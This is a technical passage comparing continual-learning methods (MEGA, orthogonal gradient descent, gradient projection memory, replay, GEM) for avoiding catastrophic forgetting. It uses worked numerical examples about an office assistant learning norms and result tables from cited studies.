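A-GEM always has α₁ = 1. Its α₂ is zero for an acute angle and −gᵀg_ref / g_refᵀg_ref for an obtuse one. These weights depend on the gradients alone, so A-GEM gives the new task full weight even when the network has nearly mastered it and is doing badly on the old ones. Guo and colleagues offer two replacements, MEGA-I and MEGA-II. With L_new for the loss on the new task and L_ref for the loss on the memory batch, MEGA-I uses

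g̃ = g + (L_ref / L_new) g_ref

until L_new falls to a small threshold, and from then on g̃ = g_ref, so that it trains only on the memory.

If the office assistant's loss is 0.8 on norm C and 0.4 on the memory, α₂ is 0.5 and g̃ is (−1.75, 3.25, 1). The loss on A still rises, by 1.75η. With the same gradients, the loss on A would stop rising only once the loss on C had fallen to 0.1, where α₂ is 4 and g̃ is (0, 5, 1).

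MEGA-I also lacks A-GEM's guarantee about the average. With the gradient (−2, 1, 1) and the same losses, α₂ is again 0.5, half the value A-GEM would use, and the average loss on the old norms rises by η/4. MEGA-I allows this increase because their loss is lower than the new norm's.

MEGA-II keeps the length of g and changes only its direction. It chooses the angle β between g̃ and g that maximises

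L_new cos β + L_ref cos(φ − β)

where φ is the angle between g and g_ref. The result points along L_new ĝ + L_ref ĝ_ref. If the two losses are equal, it lies halfway between the gradients. If the memory loss is zero, it is simply g. MEGA-II relaxes the same guarantee, since an obtuse angle and a high enough loss on the new task can still produce a step that raises the memory loss.

Guo and colleagues tested both methods on the digits, the photographs, the birds and a sequence of animal-recognition tasks. They also tried fixing both weights at 1, which amounts to replay because it adds the gradient from stored examples to the new gradient at every step.

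| Average accuracy | Digits | Photographs | Birds | Animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-GEM | 89.3% | 61.3% | 61.8% | 45.0% |
| Both weights equal to 1 | 90.7% | 64.7% | 79.4% | 53.6% |
| MEGA-I | 91.1% | 66.1% | 79.7% | 54.8% |
| MEGA-II | 91.2% | 66.1% | 80.6% | 54.3% |

The fixed sum beat A-GEM on all four, and balancing the losses added at most about 1.5 points. Most of MEGA's gain therefore comes from training on the memory at every step, whether or not there is a conflict. This approach did less well in Hu and colleagues' tests, where replay slightly beat A-GEM on digits but reached only 45.0% on photographs, against 58.6% for A-GEM.

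MEGA-I also loses its advantage when examples are scarce, as they would be for an operator who writes a few hundred cases per norm. A NeurIPS reviewer noticed that A-GEM did as well as MEGA-I or slightly better with 200 to 600 examples per scrambled-digit task. Guo and colleagues attribute this to the new task's gradient, which is usually much longer than the memory's when there is little data and so dominates the sum. MEGA-II scales both gradients to the same length before weighing them, and it did better than either method here.

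## Orthogonal gradient descent leaves earlier outputs unchanged

GEM and A-GEM evaluate a training step by its effect on the loss. In *Orthogonal Gradient Descent for Continual Learning*, Farajtabar, Azizan and colleagues (2019) instead proposed keeping the network's outputs on earlier tasks constant, even where a change would improve them.

Suppose the company's lawyers have approved the office assistant's replies to 300 cases about harassment reports. A GEM step may lower the average loss on those cases while changing some of the approved replies, and the lawyers would then have to read all the replies again. If the replies stay the same, the approval still holds.

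OGD also protects each stored example separately, whereas GEM lets gains on some of a norm's cases make up for losses on others.

### Output gradients and loss gradients

A classifier's outputs are scores, one for each possible answer, which a further formula turns into probabilities. Write f_j(x; θ) for the score of answer j on input x, a_j for its probability, and y_j for the target, which is 1 for the right answer and 0 for the others. With the usual loss, the gradient on one example is

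∇L = Σ (a_j − y_j) ∇f_j

Each output gradient ∇f_j points in the direction that raises score j fastest. In the loss gradient, each output gradient is multiplied by the remaining error for that output. If the assistant chooses between two replies and gives the right one a probability of 0.99, both multipliers have size 0.01. At a probability of 0.60, they have size 0.40. The multipliers for a case the assistant handles well are therefore about a fortieth the size of those for a case it is unsure of.

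GEM tests only the angle, so a short gradient would do no harm by itself. But the cases that the assistant still gets wrong dominate the average gradient, so an update can pass the test while spoiling several correct replies. If the network fitted every stored case perfectly, the loss gradient would be zero and the constraint would not rule out any update. Farajtabar and colleagues store the output gradients instead because these don't shrink with the error.

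### The algorithm

The first-order rule applies to outputs as well as to losses:

f_j(x; θ − ηg̃) − f_j(x; θ) ≈ −η⟨∇f_j(x; θ), g̃⟩

A step orthogonal to ∇f_j leaves score j unchanged, to first order. When training on a task ends, OGD computes and stores output gradients for some of the task's examples. It can then discard the examples, which Farajtabar and colleagues consider an advantage when the data is private.

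A task with n examples and c possible answers has n × c output gradients. Farajtabar and colleagues compared storing the gradients of all the scores, the gradient of their average, and the gradient of the right answer's score alone. They chose the right answer's score, which did slightly better for the same number of stored gradients, perhaps because it covers more examples. But this choice weakens the protection, because it holds only the score of the discreet reply constant. The score of the indiscreet reply can still rise, which makes the assistant more likely to give the secret away.

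Stored gradients usually overlap, so OGD first makes them perpendicular by the Gram–Schmidt procedure. The first gradient, u₁, becomes v₁ unchanged. Each later one loses its components along the directions already in the store:

v_i = u_i − Σ (⟨u_i, v_j⟩ / ⟨v_j, v_j⟩) v_j, for j < i

At every step on the next task, OGD subtracts from the new gradient its component along each stored direction:

g̃ = g − Σ (⟨g, v_i⟩ / ⟨v_i, v_i⟩) v_i

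An example shows why Gram–Schmidt is necessary. Suppose one stored case about confidences has the output gradient (1, 0, 0). A second case, in which a colleague asks who wrote a confidential report, involves both old norms and has the gradient (1, 1, 0). Subtracting the components of g = (−2, 3, 1) along these two gradients directly gives (−0.5, 2.5, 1), which still changes both outputs. Gram–Schmidt replaces the second gradient with (0, 1, 0). Subtracting the components of g along (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) then gives (0, 0, 1), which changes neither output.

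### Why the new loss still falls

Let p be the part of g that OGD removes, so that g = g̃ + p. Since p is a combination of stored directions and g̃ is perpendicular to all of them, ⟨g̃, p⟩ = 0. Therefore

⟨g, g̃⟩ = ⟨g̃ + p, g̃⟩ = ‖g̃‖²

As under GEM, a small enough step lowers the new loss whenever g̃ is not zero.

If g lies within the protected directions, g̃ is zero and learning stops. Farajtabar and colleagues count zero as a descent direction in their proof, but their claim that a small enough step always reduces the loss fails in this case. *Semantic Projection for Continual Self-Evolution of Language Agents* (2026), which adapts OGD to skills that AI agents keep as text, treats taking no step as the correct outcome. For the operator, a zero g̃ would mean that the assistant can make no progress on norm C from its current weights without changing some output she asked to keep.

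In the running example, suppose the output gradients for norm A lie along the first axis and those for norm B along the second. OGD then uses g̃ = (0, 0, 1).

| Step | Direction | Change in loss on A | Change in loss on B | Change in loss on C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | (−2, 3, 1) | +2η | −3η | −14η |
| GEM | (0, 3, 1) | 0 | −3η | −10η |
| A-GEM | (−2, 3, 1) | +2η | −3η | −14η |
| OGD | (0, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 | −1η |

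OGD removes the harmful change in the first parameter and also the change in the second, which would have improved both B and C. Subtracting the component along v gives the same result as subtracting the component along −v, so OGD blocks improvements as well as damage. If the assistant reveals a secret in one of the stored cases, OGD preserves that output too, so the operator would have to leave such cases out.

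Orthogonal gradient descent also leaves less room to learn, because each stored gradient removes one dimension from the space in which the network can still move. Farajtabar and colleagues point out that a large network always has some direction left. Their network had about 90,000 parameters, and 200 stored gradients for each of five tasks take up at most 1,000 dimensions. But a free direction helps only if moving along it reduces the new loss. In the example, a third of the directions remain free, yet the loss on C falls by only a fourteenth as much as under plain training. The gradients of related norms may overlap heavily.

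Storage also grows with every task, and each stored gradient contains one number per parameter. For a language model with eight billion parameters, 200 gradients would take 3.2 terabytes for each norm.

### The results, early and late

Farajtabar and colleagues trained a small network on sequences of five digit-recognition tasks, with five passes over each task. OGD stored 200 gradients per task, and A-GEM stored 200 examples. They used scrambled, rotated and split digits. In the split version, each task is to tell two digits apart and has its own output layer. The averages here are the means of their five published accuracies.

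| Final accuracy | Scrambled: first task | Scrambled: average | Rotated: first task | Rotated: average | Split: third task | Split: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sequential training | 60.6% | 79.6% | 62.9% | 83.4% | 90.3% | 94.3% |
| EWC | 64.5% | 80.6% | 61.9% | 83.5% | 91.1% | 94.8% |
| A-GEM | 85.5% | 89.4% | 72.6% | 87.3% | 86.5% | 93.5% |
| OGD | 79.5% | 88.4% | 75.6% | 88.3% | 98.0% | 98.8% |
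| All tasks together | 93.2% | 91.1% | 92.1% | 93.1% | 98.8% | 99.1% |

On scrambled digits, OGD forgot much less than plain training but lost more of the first task than A-GEM did. On rotated digits, it did slightly better than A-GEM. It clearly beat A-GEM only on split digits, where A-GEM did worse than plain training. Telling two digits apart is easy, so the network probably fitted most stored examples almost perfectly, leaving A-GEM little loss gradient to work from. That would fit the argument for using output gradients.

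After training on a second rotated task, accuracy on the first rose with the number of stored gradients, from 76.4% with 20 to 82.9% with 200 and 87.1% with 2,000. Large learning rates made OGD perform worse, sometimes worse than A-GEM. Farajtabar and colleagues report that every method they tried, including their own, failed badly on very dissimilar tasks, such as digits rotated by more than 90 degrees.

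OGD did worse in later comparisons. *Gradient Projection Memory for Continual Learning* (Saha, Garg and Roy, 2021) tested it on ten scrambled-digit tasks. It averaged 82.6% accuracy, slightly below GEM and A-GEM and well below replay at 87.2% and EWC at 90.0%. *Mitigating Forgetting in Continual Learning with Selective Gradient Projection* (Singh, Dhaulakhandi and colleagues, 2026) tested it on split digits again. OGD ended with 99.9% on the first task and 42.7% on the fifth. No later task could have disturbed the fifth, so the network never learned it properly. OGD's average of 68.0% was below the 75.7% of plain training. But EWC averaged only about 34% in the same study, so the settings may have suited some methods badly.

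### A guarantee for very wide networks

OGD keeps using gradients computed at the end of each task, which become outdated as the parameters change. *Generalisation Guarantees for Continual Learning with Orthogonal Gradient Descent* (Bennani, Doan and Sugiyama, 2020) studies an idealised case in which the gradients do not become outdated.

In an extremely wide network, each parameter has to move only a tiny distance for the network to fit its data, so the output gradients barely change during training. In the limit of infinite width they don't change at all, and the output becomes a linear function of the parameters:

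f(x; θ) = f(x; θ₀) + ⟨∇f(x; θ₀), θ − θ₀⟩

where θ₀ is the starting point. Researchers call this the neural tangent kernel regime. The tangent kernel is the inner product of the output gradients at two inputs, which measures how far a step that raises the output on one also raises it on the other. In this regime it stays constant.

The guarantee then has a short proof. Let x be a training example from an earlier task whose output gradient, ∇f(x), OGD has stored. Every later step is perpendicular to ∇f(x), so their sum Δ is too. The output on x has therefore changed by ⟨∇f(x), Δ⟩ = 0, no matter how many tasks came in between.

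This protection covers only examples whose gradients are stored. Extending it to all the training data requires unlimited memory, and even then it wouldn't cover new examples of the same task. For those, Bennani and colleagues derive upper bounds on the error. The bound for plain training has a term for forgetting that OGD's bound lacks, though a smaller upper bound doesn't prove that the error itself is smaller. Both bounds also contain a term that grows when successive tasks are dissimilar.

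The regime itself may account for some of the reduction in forgetting. *On the Theory of Continual Learning with Gradient Descent for Neural Networks* (2025) identifies conditions in the same regime under which plain gradient descent, with no protection for old tasks, achieves arbitrarily small forgetting.

In experiments by Bennani and colleagues, widening the network reduced OGD's forgetting of stored examples, as the theorem predicts. Forgetting on test images remained large, at 9.7 points on fifteen scrambled-digit tasks, 17.8 on fifteen rotated ones, 20.9 on photographs and 13.0 on birds. The network for birds had 1,166 parameters per training example, compared with two for the digits, so it should have come closest to meeting the theorem's assumptions. Recomputing the stored gradients after each task halved forgetting on rotated digits but made no real difference on photographs or birds.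 Much of the forgetting there probably came from images whose gradients were not stored.

### Storing a layer's inputs

Saha and colleagues replaced OGD's long gradients with much shorter vectors derived from each layer's inputs. A layer multiplies its input x by a matrix of weights, W, so changing the weights by ΔW changes the result by ΔWx. If ΔWx = 0, the layer's response to x stays exactly the same, however large the change. If every layer meets this condition for its own inputs, the network's output stays the same too. This argument doesn't rely on a first-order approximation or on old gradients that may be out of date, and the method allows higher learning rates than OGD.

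Their method, gradient projection memory (GPM), therefore protects directions in each layer's input. At the end of a task, it passes a random sample of examples through the network and collects the inputs to every layer. It then applies singular value decomposition, which finds perpendicular directions in order of how much of the data lies along them. GPM stores just enough of these to account for, say, 95% or 99% of the inputs' total squared length. If M is the matrix with the stored directions as its columns, the update for that layer is

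g̃ = g − gMMᵀ

GPM's threshold relaxes OGD's rule by leaving the last few per cent unprotected. In a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, each direction GPM stores takes 1,000 numbers, while each gradient OGD stores takes a million. On the ten scrambled-digit tasks, GPM used about 400 times less memory than OGD and averaged 93.9% accuracy. Its training took 245 seconds in total, compared with 1,658 for OGD.

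However, each of these short directions blocks much more. Protecting one input direction freezes the response of all 1,000 outputs to it, and the layer has only 1,000 input directions. After training on five dissimilar image datasets, GPM had constrained 78% of the gradient space. Saha and colleagues acknowledge that the network can learn nothing new once the memory is full. A question about an employee's plans probably produces similar layer inputs whether the relevant norm is keeping confidences or answering managers, so GPM could block much of what the assistant needs to learn for norm C.

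GPM is still in use. *Spectral Imbalance Causes Forgetting in Low-Rank Continual Adaptation* (2026) builds it into low-rank adaptation, which fine-tunes a large model by training small matrices added to it.

### Separate subspaces and partial projection

In *Continual Learning in Low-rank Orthogonal Subspaces*, Chaudhry, Khan and colleagues (2020) assigned each task in advance its own set of directions in the second-to-last layer, perpendicular to those of other tasks, so that gradients from different tasks can't interfere there. They reduced interference in earlier layers by keeping the weight matrices orthonormal, which preserves the angles between gradients during backpropagation. The method stores one fixed projection for each task and a few old examples. It continues to train on those examples, so it doesn't hold old outputs constant as OGD aims to, and performance on old tasks can improve.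 In a three-layer network, it raised average accuracy by up to 13% over replay and cut forgetting by up to 66%.

With 1,000 features and fifty norms, each norm would get twenty directions, and the operator would have to enlarge the layer to add more norms. She would also have to tell the network which norm applies to each question. That is easy with labelled image tasks but hard in an office, where a manager's question about an employee may involve three norms at once.

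Saha and Roy (2023), in *Continual Learning with Scaled Gradient Projection*, kept GPM's stored directions but stopped treating them all as equally important. Each direction gets an importance λ between 0 and 1, and the network may take 1 − λ of the step along it:

λ_i = (α + 1)σ_i / (ασ_i + σ_max)

Here the singular value σ_i measures how much of the old task's input lies along direction i. σ_max is the largest singular value, and α is a setting. A very large α makes every λ equal to 1, which reduces the method to GPM.

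We can apply the same scaling to the office example with α = 1, taking the first axis as the most important direction and giving the second half its singular value. The importances are then 1 and 2/3, and the step is (0, 1, 1). The loss on B falls by η and the loss on C by 4η, both better than under OGD. With the importances swapped, the step would be (−2/3, 0, 1) and the loss on A would rise by two thirds of η, because scaling does not distinguish harmful changes from helpful ones.

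On ten photograph tasks, the scaled method had an average accuracy of 76.1%, compared with 72.5% for GPM. Its backward transfer was −0.01, compared with zero for GPM. Most of the gain came from learning new tasks better. Two other relaxations of GPM, one of which also replays old examples, reached just over 74%. As tasks accumulate, the importances rise towards 1 and the method restricts updates more.

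Saha and Roy trained a network on a series of Atari games, and it forgot catastrophically when they passed projected gradients into Adam, a standard optimiser. Adam rescales each parameter's step separately, which can turn a projected step back towards the protected directions. They therefore projected Adam's output instead.

### Selective projection in 2026

*FOGO* (2026) addresses OGD's storage problem. It multiplies each gradient by a random matrix of 1s and −1s, which produces a vector with far fewer entries while roughly preserving the distances between gradients. It then uses these shorter vectors to find representative directions.

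Singh and colleagues store at most 200 past gradients and project only some of the steps. In each layer, their method compares the new gradient with a random sample of the stored ones and finds the highest cosine similarity. If this is above an upper threshold, the method takes the plain step. If it is below roughly zero, meaning that every sampled gradient opposes the new one, the method discards the step. Otherwise, it projects the step as OGD does. On split digits, this reduced memory from 1,442 to 154 megabytes, and average accuracy was higher than OGD's. On most of their other benchmarks, average accuracy was lower than OGD's. For example, it was 61.5% to 65.3% on a set of small photographs in ten classes, compared with 68.0% for OGD.

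The test uses the best cosine in the sample, so it can accept a gradient that agrees with one stored direction but opposes another. Singh and colleagues argue that accepted steps are safe because even the worst cosine in the sample is positive, but the test does not check this. In the office example, the cosine between g and g_A is −0.53, and between g and g_B it is 0.802. Singh and colleagues tried acceptance thresholds from 0.80 to 0.95. At 0.80, the test would accept the plain step if the sample contained both directions, and the loss on A would rise by 2η.

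## Replay trains on old and new norms together

Replay trains on stored examples of the earlier norms, while GEM and A-GEM use such examples only to correct harmful steps. The office assistant's operator has already written a few hundred cases each about confidences and credit, and she wants the assistant to keep handling both well. The simplest plan is to mix those cases into the training data for norm C.

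### The joint loss

Training then minimises the joint loss:

L_joint(θ) = L_A(θ) + L_B(θ) + L_C(θ)

If the operator kept all the old cases, this is the loss she would have used had she known all three norms from the start. If she kept only some, the first two terms are estimates. The objective covers all three norms, whereas the objective in GEM and A-GEM covers only norm C. If the assistant's performance on an old norm has already declined, GEM doesn't require it to recover, but replay keeps training on the old cases for as long as the assistant gets them wrong.

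Replay is also easy to run. In *On Tiny Episodic Memories in Continual Learning*, Chaudhry, Rohrbach and colleagues (2019) add ten stored examples to every batch of ten new ones and take one ordinary gradient step on all twenty. This needs no quadratic program or stored gradients.

The operator has to choose how to weight the old and new norms. Equal batches of old and new data give the new norm half the weight however many old norms there are, so with fifty old norms, each gets a hundredth. Hess, Tuytelaars and van de Ven (2023), in *Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning*, instead give every task an equal share. When training on the nth task, they multiply the new loss by 1/n and the average old loss by 1 − 1/n.

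### Overfitting a small memory

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato rejected replay because they expected overfitting. Two years later, Chaudhry and colleagues, including Ranzato and the other developers of A-GEM, tested that expectation by training networks on scrambled digits and three sets of photographs, with one pass over each task. Replay beat A-GEM with the same memory. On the CIFAR-100 photographs, its lead in average accuracy was 1.7% with one stored example per class and more than 5% with thirteen. Even with one example per class, replay beat methods without memory by 7% to 17% across the four benchmarks.

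They attribute this to the new data, which acts as a regulariser. Each update also has to fit new examples that keep changing, which prevents the network from overfitting the stored ones. They also found that GEM and A-GEM underfit the training data.

Replay from a small memory is still less accurate than full replay, which keeps all the old data. Hess and colleagues compared the two, storing 100 examples per class in the small memory. In runs with several passes over each task, final accuracy on rotated digits was 91.9% with the small memory and 97.5% with full replay. On CIFAR-100 photographs divided into ten tasks, it was 22.8% and 32.2%. The fear of overfitting was exaggerated, but an operator who can keep every case should do so.

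How she fills the memory matters most when it is small. Reservoir sampling gives every example seen so far the same chance of being kept. Chaudhry and colleagues found that it worked best with larger memories. With fewer than about three examples per class, it often dropped some early classes entirely, and methods that reserved places for every class did better. The office assistant's operator would likewise need to reserve places for rare cases such as harassment reports.

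### The four updates compared

In the office example, the gradient of the joint loss is the sum of the three gradients:

(−2, 3, 1) + (1, 0, 0) + (0, 1, 0) = (−1, 4, 1)

A step against this gradient raises the loss on A by η, and lowers the loss on B by 4η and on C by 15η.

| Method | Direction | Length | Change in loss on A | Change in loss on B | Change in loss on C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEM | (0, 3, 1) | 3.2 | 0 | −3η | −10η |
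| A-GEM | (−2, 3, 1) | 3.7 | +2η | −3η | −14η |
| OGD | (0, 0, 1) | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | −1η |
| Replay | (−1, 4, 1) | 4.2 | +1η | −4η | −15η |

These steps differ in length, so the table exaggerates replay's advantage. If every step had length 1, A-GEM's would lower the loss on C by 3.7η, replay's by 3.5η, GEM's by 3.2η and OGD's by 1η. A-GEM's lowers it most because its step here is the plain gradient, the direction that lowers the new loss fastest. Replay's direction lowers the sum of the three losses fastest, by 4.2η, but GEM's would lower it by almost as much, 4.1η.

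GEM and replay both add multiples of the gradients for the old norms to the gradient for the new one. Replay fixes these multiples in advance, here at 1 for each norm, while GEM recalculates them at every step, here as 2 for A and 0 for B. Replay therefore improves B more than GEM does, but its weight on A is too small to prevent harm to A.

That harm may be temporary. At this step, the loss on C pushes the first parameter up with a slope of −2, and the loss on A pushes it down with a slope of only 1. Suppose that after some training the assistant has mostly learned norm C, so C's slope has shrunk to −0.5, and the damage to A has increased A's slope to 1.2. The slopes now sum to +0.7, so training moves the parameter back down and the loss on A falls again. Replay lets the network breach norm A during training so that it does better on all three norms at the end.

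### The stability gap

Researchers overlooked such breaches for years because they usually tested a network only after it finished each task. De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars (2022), in *Continual evaluation for lifelong learning*, tested after every training step instead. They found that accuracy on earlier tasks dropped sharply when training on a new task began, then partly recovered. They named this drop the stability gap.

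The temporary drop in accuracy on earlier tasks can be very large. In one test, a network with replay learned 100 classes of photographs in twenty tasks and had to tell all the classes apart without being given the task each image came from. Its final average accuracy was 32.9%. But De Lange and colleagues also recorded the lowest accuracy on each earlier task at any point after the network had learned it, and these lows averaged 0.5%. At some point, the network had misclassified almost every image from each earlier task. They had chosen the training settings that gave the best final accuracy, so poor tuning doesn't explain the drop. It also appeared with penalties such as EWC's and with constraints computed from stored examples, and it grew as successive tasks became less alike.

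A better memory does not close the gap, even though it improves replay's estimate of the loss on old tasks. Hess and colleagues replayed all the old data on Domain CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-100 in which each of five tasks contains different members of the same twenty categories. Accuracy on the first task still dropped severely each time a new task began.

The relative sizes of the gradients may explain this. When training on norms A and B ends, their losses are low and their gradients are small, while the gradient for norm C is large. The joint gradient is the sum of all three, so it points in almost the same direction as the gradient for C alone. A and B have little influence on the update until the network has become worse at them.

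The drop may still be avoidable. Hess and colleagues point to earlier experiments that trained a network on one task and then on the joint loss. Loss on the first task stayed low along the straight line between the parameters before and after joint training. So a path that keeps this loss low seems to exist, but ordinary gradient descent doesn't follow it.

### Adding projection to replay

This led Hess and colleagues to separate the choice of what to optimise, such as the new loss or the joint loss, from the choice of how to optimise it, with plain or projected gradient steps. GEM and A-GEM had always applied projection to the new loss, but an operator could also apply it to the joint loss. Training would then optimise for good performance on every norm while avoiding steps that damage the old ones.

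They expected this combination to reduce the stability gap, and hoped it would also speed up learning and improve the final result. They registered their hypotheses and experiments in advance. Besides rotated digits and Domain CIFAR-100, they used CIFAR-100 divided into ten tasks and Mini-ImageNet, another set of photographs, divided into twenty. These are the results for replay from 100 stored examples per class, with several passes over each task. "Lowest" is the average of the earlier tasks' lowest accuracies.

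| Accuracy (%) | Replay: final | Replay: lowest | With GEM's projection: final | With GEM's projection: lowest | With A-GEM's projection: final | With A-GEM's projection: lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated digits | 91.9 | 83.1 | 93.7 | 84.1 | 91.8 | 82.5 |
| Domain CIFAR-100 | 48.6 | 33.2 | 23.9 | 7.2 | 48.6 | 34.0 |
| Split CIFAR-100 | 22.8 | 12.4 | 7.1 | 0.0 | 22.4 | 12.1 |
| Split Mini-ImageNet | 16.9 | 8.6 | 4.7 | 0.0 | 16.9 | 8.3 |

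GEM's projection helped on rotated digits but made accuracy collapse on photographs, sometimes even when combined with full replay. On Mini-ImageNet, adding the projection to full replay cut final accuracy from 28.1% to 3.3%. A-GEM's projection made no real difference in any test, including when it was added to two more elaborate replay methods.

The formula for the joint gradient explains much of A-GEM's lack of effect. On the nth task, the gradient is (1/n)g + (1 − 1/n)g_old, where g_old is the gradient of the average loss on the stored examples. Its inner product with g_old is negative only if

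⟨g, g_old⟩ < −(n − 1)‖g_old‖²

Replay already adds so much of the old gradient that A-GEM rarely has anything to correct, and the condition for a correction becomes harder to meet as n grows. In the single-pass runs on Domain CIFAR-100, A-GEM didn't change a single step. Replay alone also showed no clear stability gap on photographs in those runs, so there was little for A-GEM to fix.

GEM probably failed more because of the memory strength γ than because of projection itself. Hess and colleagues followed the public code for GEM, which requires every multiplier to be at least γ whenever a step violates any constraint, and they used the standard value of 0.5. In extra runs outside the registered plan, the collapse on Domain CIFAR-100 came later as they lowered γ, and it disappeared below 0.05. With γ at 0.5, each corrected step adds at least half of every old gradient to what replay already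 included. This adds the equivalent of at least one full gradient when there are two earlier tasks, as on the third set of rotated digits, and at least nine and a half when there are nineteen. Adding this much might make the steps long enough to destabilise training.

On rotated digits, a higher γ improved both final and lowest accuracy. The one success may therefore come more from the extra weight on old examples than from blocking harmful steps, so it is weak evidence for adding projection. GEM's projection also increased training time on split CIFAR-100 from 59 to 252 seconds, while A-GEM's added only about two seconds.

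These results count against two particular projections, but not against the distinction between what to optimise and how to optimise it. Hess and colleagues cite later work by Yoo and colleagues (2024), who improved several replay methods by changing the optimisation routine in a different way. They also cite Kamath and colleagues (2024), who found a stability gap even when the new data came from the same task as the old. If that holds for norms, training the assistant on more cases about keeping confidences could briefly make it worse at keeping them.

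### When a temporary breach matters

If the operator trains a copy of the assistant and releases it only after testing, no employee deals with the half-trained version. A stability gap then adds at most some training time, and the operator can reasonably judge replay by the final network alone.

Temporary lapses matter more if the assistant learns while people are using it. If it leaks an employee's job search on Tuesday, becoming more discreet by Friday doesn't help that employee. De Lange and colleagues also warn that someone who controls the incoming data could deliberately cause a sudden shift to make the network briefly unreliable. Occasional tests would understate the problem. When they tested the network on twenty photograph tasks only once every 1,000 steps, its average lowest accuracy was 3.6%, about seven times the figure from testing at every step.

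So the case for limiting every step is strongest when the assistant learns on the job. But GEM itself often fails to prevent temporary drops. Hess and colleagues also ran each method separately on rotated digits, with several learning rates:

| Accuracy (%) | Learning rate 0.1: final | Learning rate 0.1: lowest | Learning rate 0.001: final | Learning rate 0.001: lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sequential training | 52.8 | 20.9 | 53.2 | 31.2 |
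| A-GEM | 65.2 | 33.0 | 65.4 | 47.7 |
| GEM | 91.8 | 43.6 | 90.8 | 84.6 |
| Replay | 91.9 | 83.1 | 87.6 | 84.9 |

At the higher learning rate, GEM and replay finished with equal accuracy, but during training GEM's accuracy on earlier tasks fell about 40 points lower than replay's, which the final figures don't show. At the lower rate, GEM's accuracy fell no further than replay's and finished three points higher. This is consistent with GEM's first-order rule being more accurate for small steps, although GEM's memory strength setting also gave it some direct training on the stored examples.

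GEM still did poorly on photographs when the learning rate was small. On Domain CIFAR-100 with a learning rate of 0.001, its final accuracy was 20.4%, compared with 32.5% for A-GEM, 32.2% for plain training and 35.0% for replay. The lowest accuracy was 29.0% for replay and 4.4% for GEM. The memory strength was 0.5 here too, so a lower value might have helped GEM.

### Where the contest stands

Replay has had higher final accuracy in most of the direct comparisons, including those by Guo and colleagues and by Saha and colleagues, though A-GEM beat it on photographs in Hu and colleagues' tests. In *An Investigation of Replay-based Approaches for Continual Learning*, Bagus and Gepperth (2021) compared GEM and A-GEM with several forms of replay on digits, clothing and other small images, and were surprised that the simplest forms of replay could outperform recent, more elaborate methods.

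In a March 2026 comparison from a very different field, Elhadidy, D'Souza and Arzani (*SLE-FNO*) trained a network to predict the stress that flowing blood puts on the wall of an aneurysm. The four tasks differed in vessel shape and flow rate. The first had 160 training simulations and the others had eight each. Replay kept sixteen simulations from the first task and one each from the second and third. A score of 1 means a perfect prediction.

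| Score | First task, after training on the second | First task, at the end | Second task, at the end | Third task, at the end | Fourth task, at the end | Final average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sequential training | 0.663 | 0.572 | 0.265 | 0.192 | 0.864 | 0.473 |
| OGD | 0.836 | 0.654 | 0.390 | 0.308 | 0.859 | 0.553 |
| GEM | 0.915 | 0.754 | 0.500 | 0.420 | 0.847 | 0.630 |
| EWC | 0.808 | 0.756 | 0.794 | 0.750 | 0.785 | 0.771 |
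| Replay, random choice of examples | 0.898 | 0.837 | 0.830 | 0.724 | 0.862 | 0.813 |

After one change of task, GEM had preserved the first task slightly better than replay. By the end, GEM had lost much of its performance on the second and third tasks, while replay still scored 0.83 on the second task with a single stored simulation from that task. Choosing the stored simulations by clustering, to cover more of the variety in the data, raised replay's final average to 0.824. OGD did only a little better than plain training.

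Three methods, including Elhadidy and colleagues' own, did better still, averaging 0.872 to 0.876 with no forgetting. They froze the original network and trained a small addition for each new task. In the main comparison, these methods were given the task each input belonged to, which the office assistant wouldn't have.

The evidence on final accuracy favours replay when an operator can keep old examples, but it comes from image and blood-flow data, and none of these comparisons tested norms. OGD is still useful when she can't keep old examples. For instance, if she had taken her harassment cases from real reports, the company might have to delete them after training. She can replay invented cases for as long as she likes.

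## Whether safe single steps add up to a kept norm

An assistant that learns on the job takes many thousands of training steps, and GEM, A-GEM and OGD constrain each one using a first-order approximation. If the approximation misses a rise of 0.00001 in the loss on norm A at every step, the loss will have risen by 0.1 after ten thousand steps.

Such errors probably raise the loss on norm A more often than they lower it, so they add up instead of mostly cancelling. Training on norm A leaves the network near the bottom of A's loss, where the loss curves upwards in almost every direction, so the terms that the approximation drops nearly always raise it. Hess and colleagues also point out that projection doesn't move the minima of the new loss. Training therefore still pulls the network towards parameters that suit norm C, and any movement the constraint fails to block takes it further in that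 direction.

### Curvature and stale directions

So far, the office example has treated the loss on A as flat in the third parameter. Suppose instead that it is

L_A = x₁ + x₃²

where x₁, x₂ and x₃ are the three parameters, all starting at zero. The gradient of L_A is (1, 0, 2x₃), which at the start is still (1, 0, 0). To keep the arithmetic simple, hold the gradient for norm C fixed at g = (−2, 3, 1) and take 100 steps with η = 0.01.

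| After 100 steps | x₃ | Change in loss on A | Change in loss on C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | −1 | +3 | −14 |
| OGD | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| GEM | −0.24 | +0.001 | −9.1 |

OGD has stored the first two axes, so it moves only along the third. Its first step raises the loss on A by only 0.0001. But by the last step the true gradient for A is close to (1, 0, −2), and that step alone raises the loss by 0.02. OGD doesn't detect this because it still uses the directions it stored at the start.

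GEM recomputes g_A from the stored examples at every step. Each corrected step is perpendicular to the current g_A, so the loss on A changes only by the second-order term, which here is η² times the square of the third entry of g̃. That entry is never above 1, so 100 steps can raise the loss on A by at most 0.01. The actual rise is about 0.001, because GEM also slows the third parameter, x₃, as the loss on A gets steeper in that direction, and x₃ levels off near −0.25.

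Smaller steps help GEM but not OGD. With η = 0.001 and 1,000 steps, GEM's rise is at most 0.001, while OGD's is still 1. GEM's error depends on the length of each step, while OGD's depends on how far the weights have moved since OGD stored its gradient directions.

Farajtabar and colleagues acknowledge that this problem is inherent to working without the old data. They argue that a network with many spare parameters should have a good solution for both tasks close to its solution for the first, and that the output gradients barely change over that short distance. In their digit experiments they used a learning rate of 0.001 and found that lowering it further didn't help. They also suggest storing higher-order derivatives, which would describe how the gradients change. For their network of about 90,000 parameters, a full table of second derivatives for a single output would have about eight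 billion entries.

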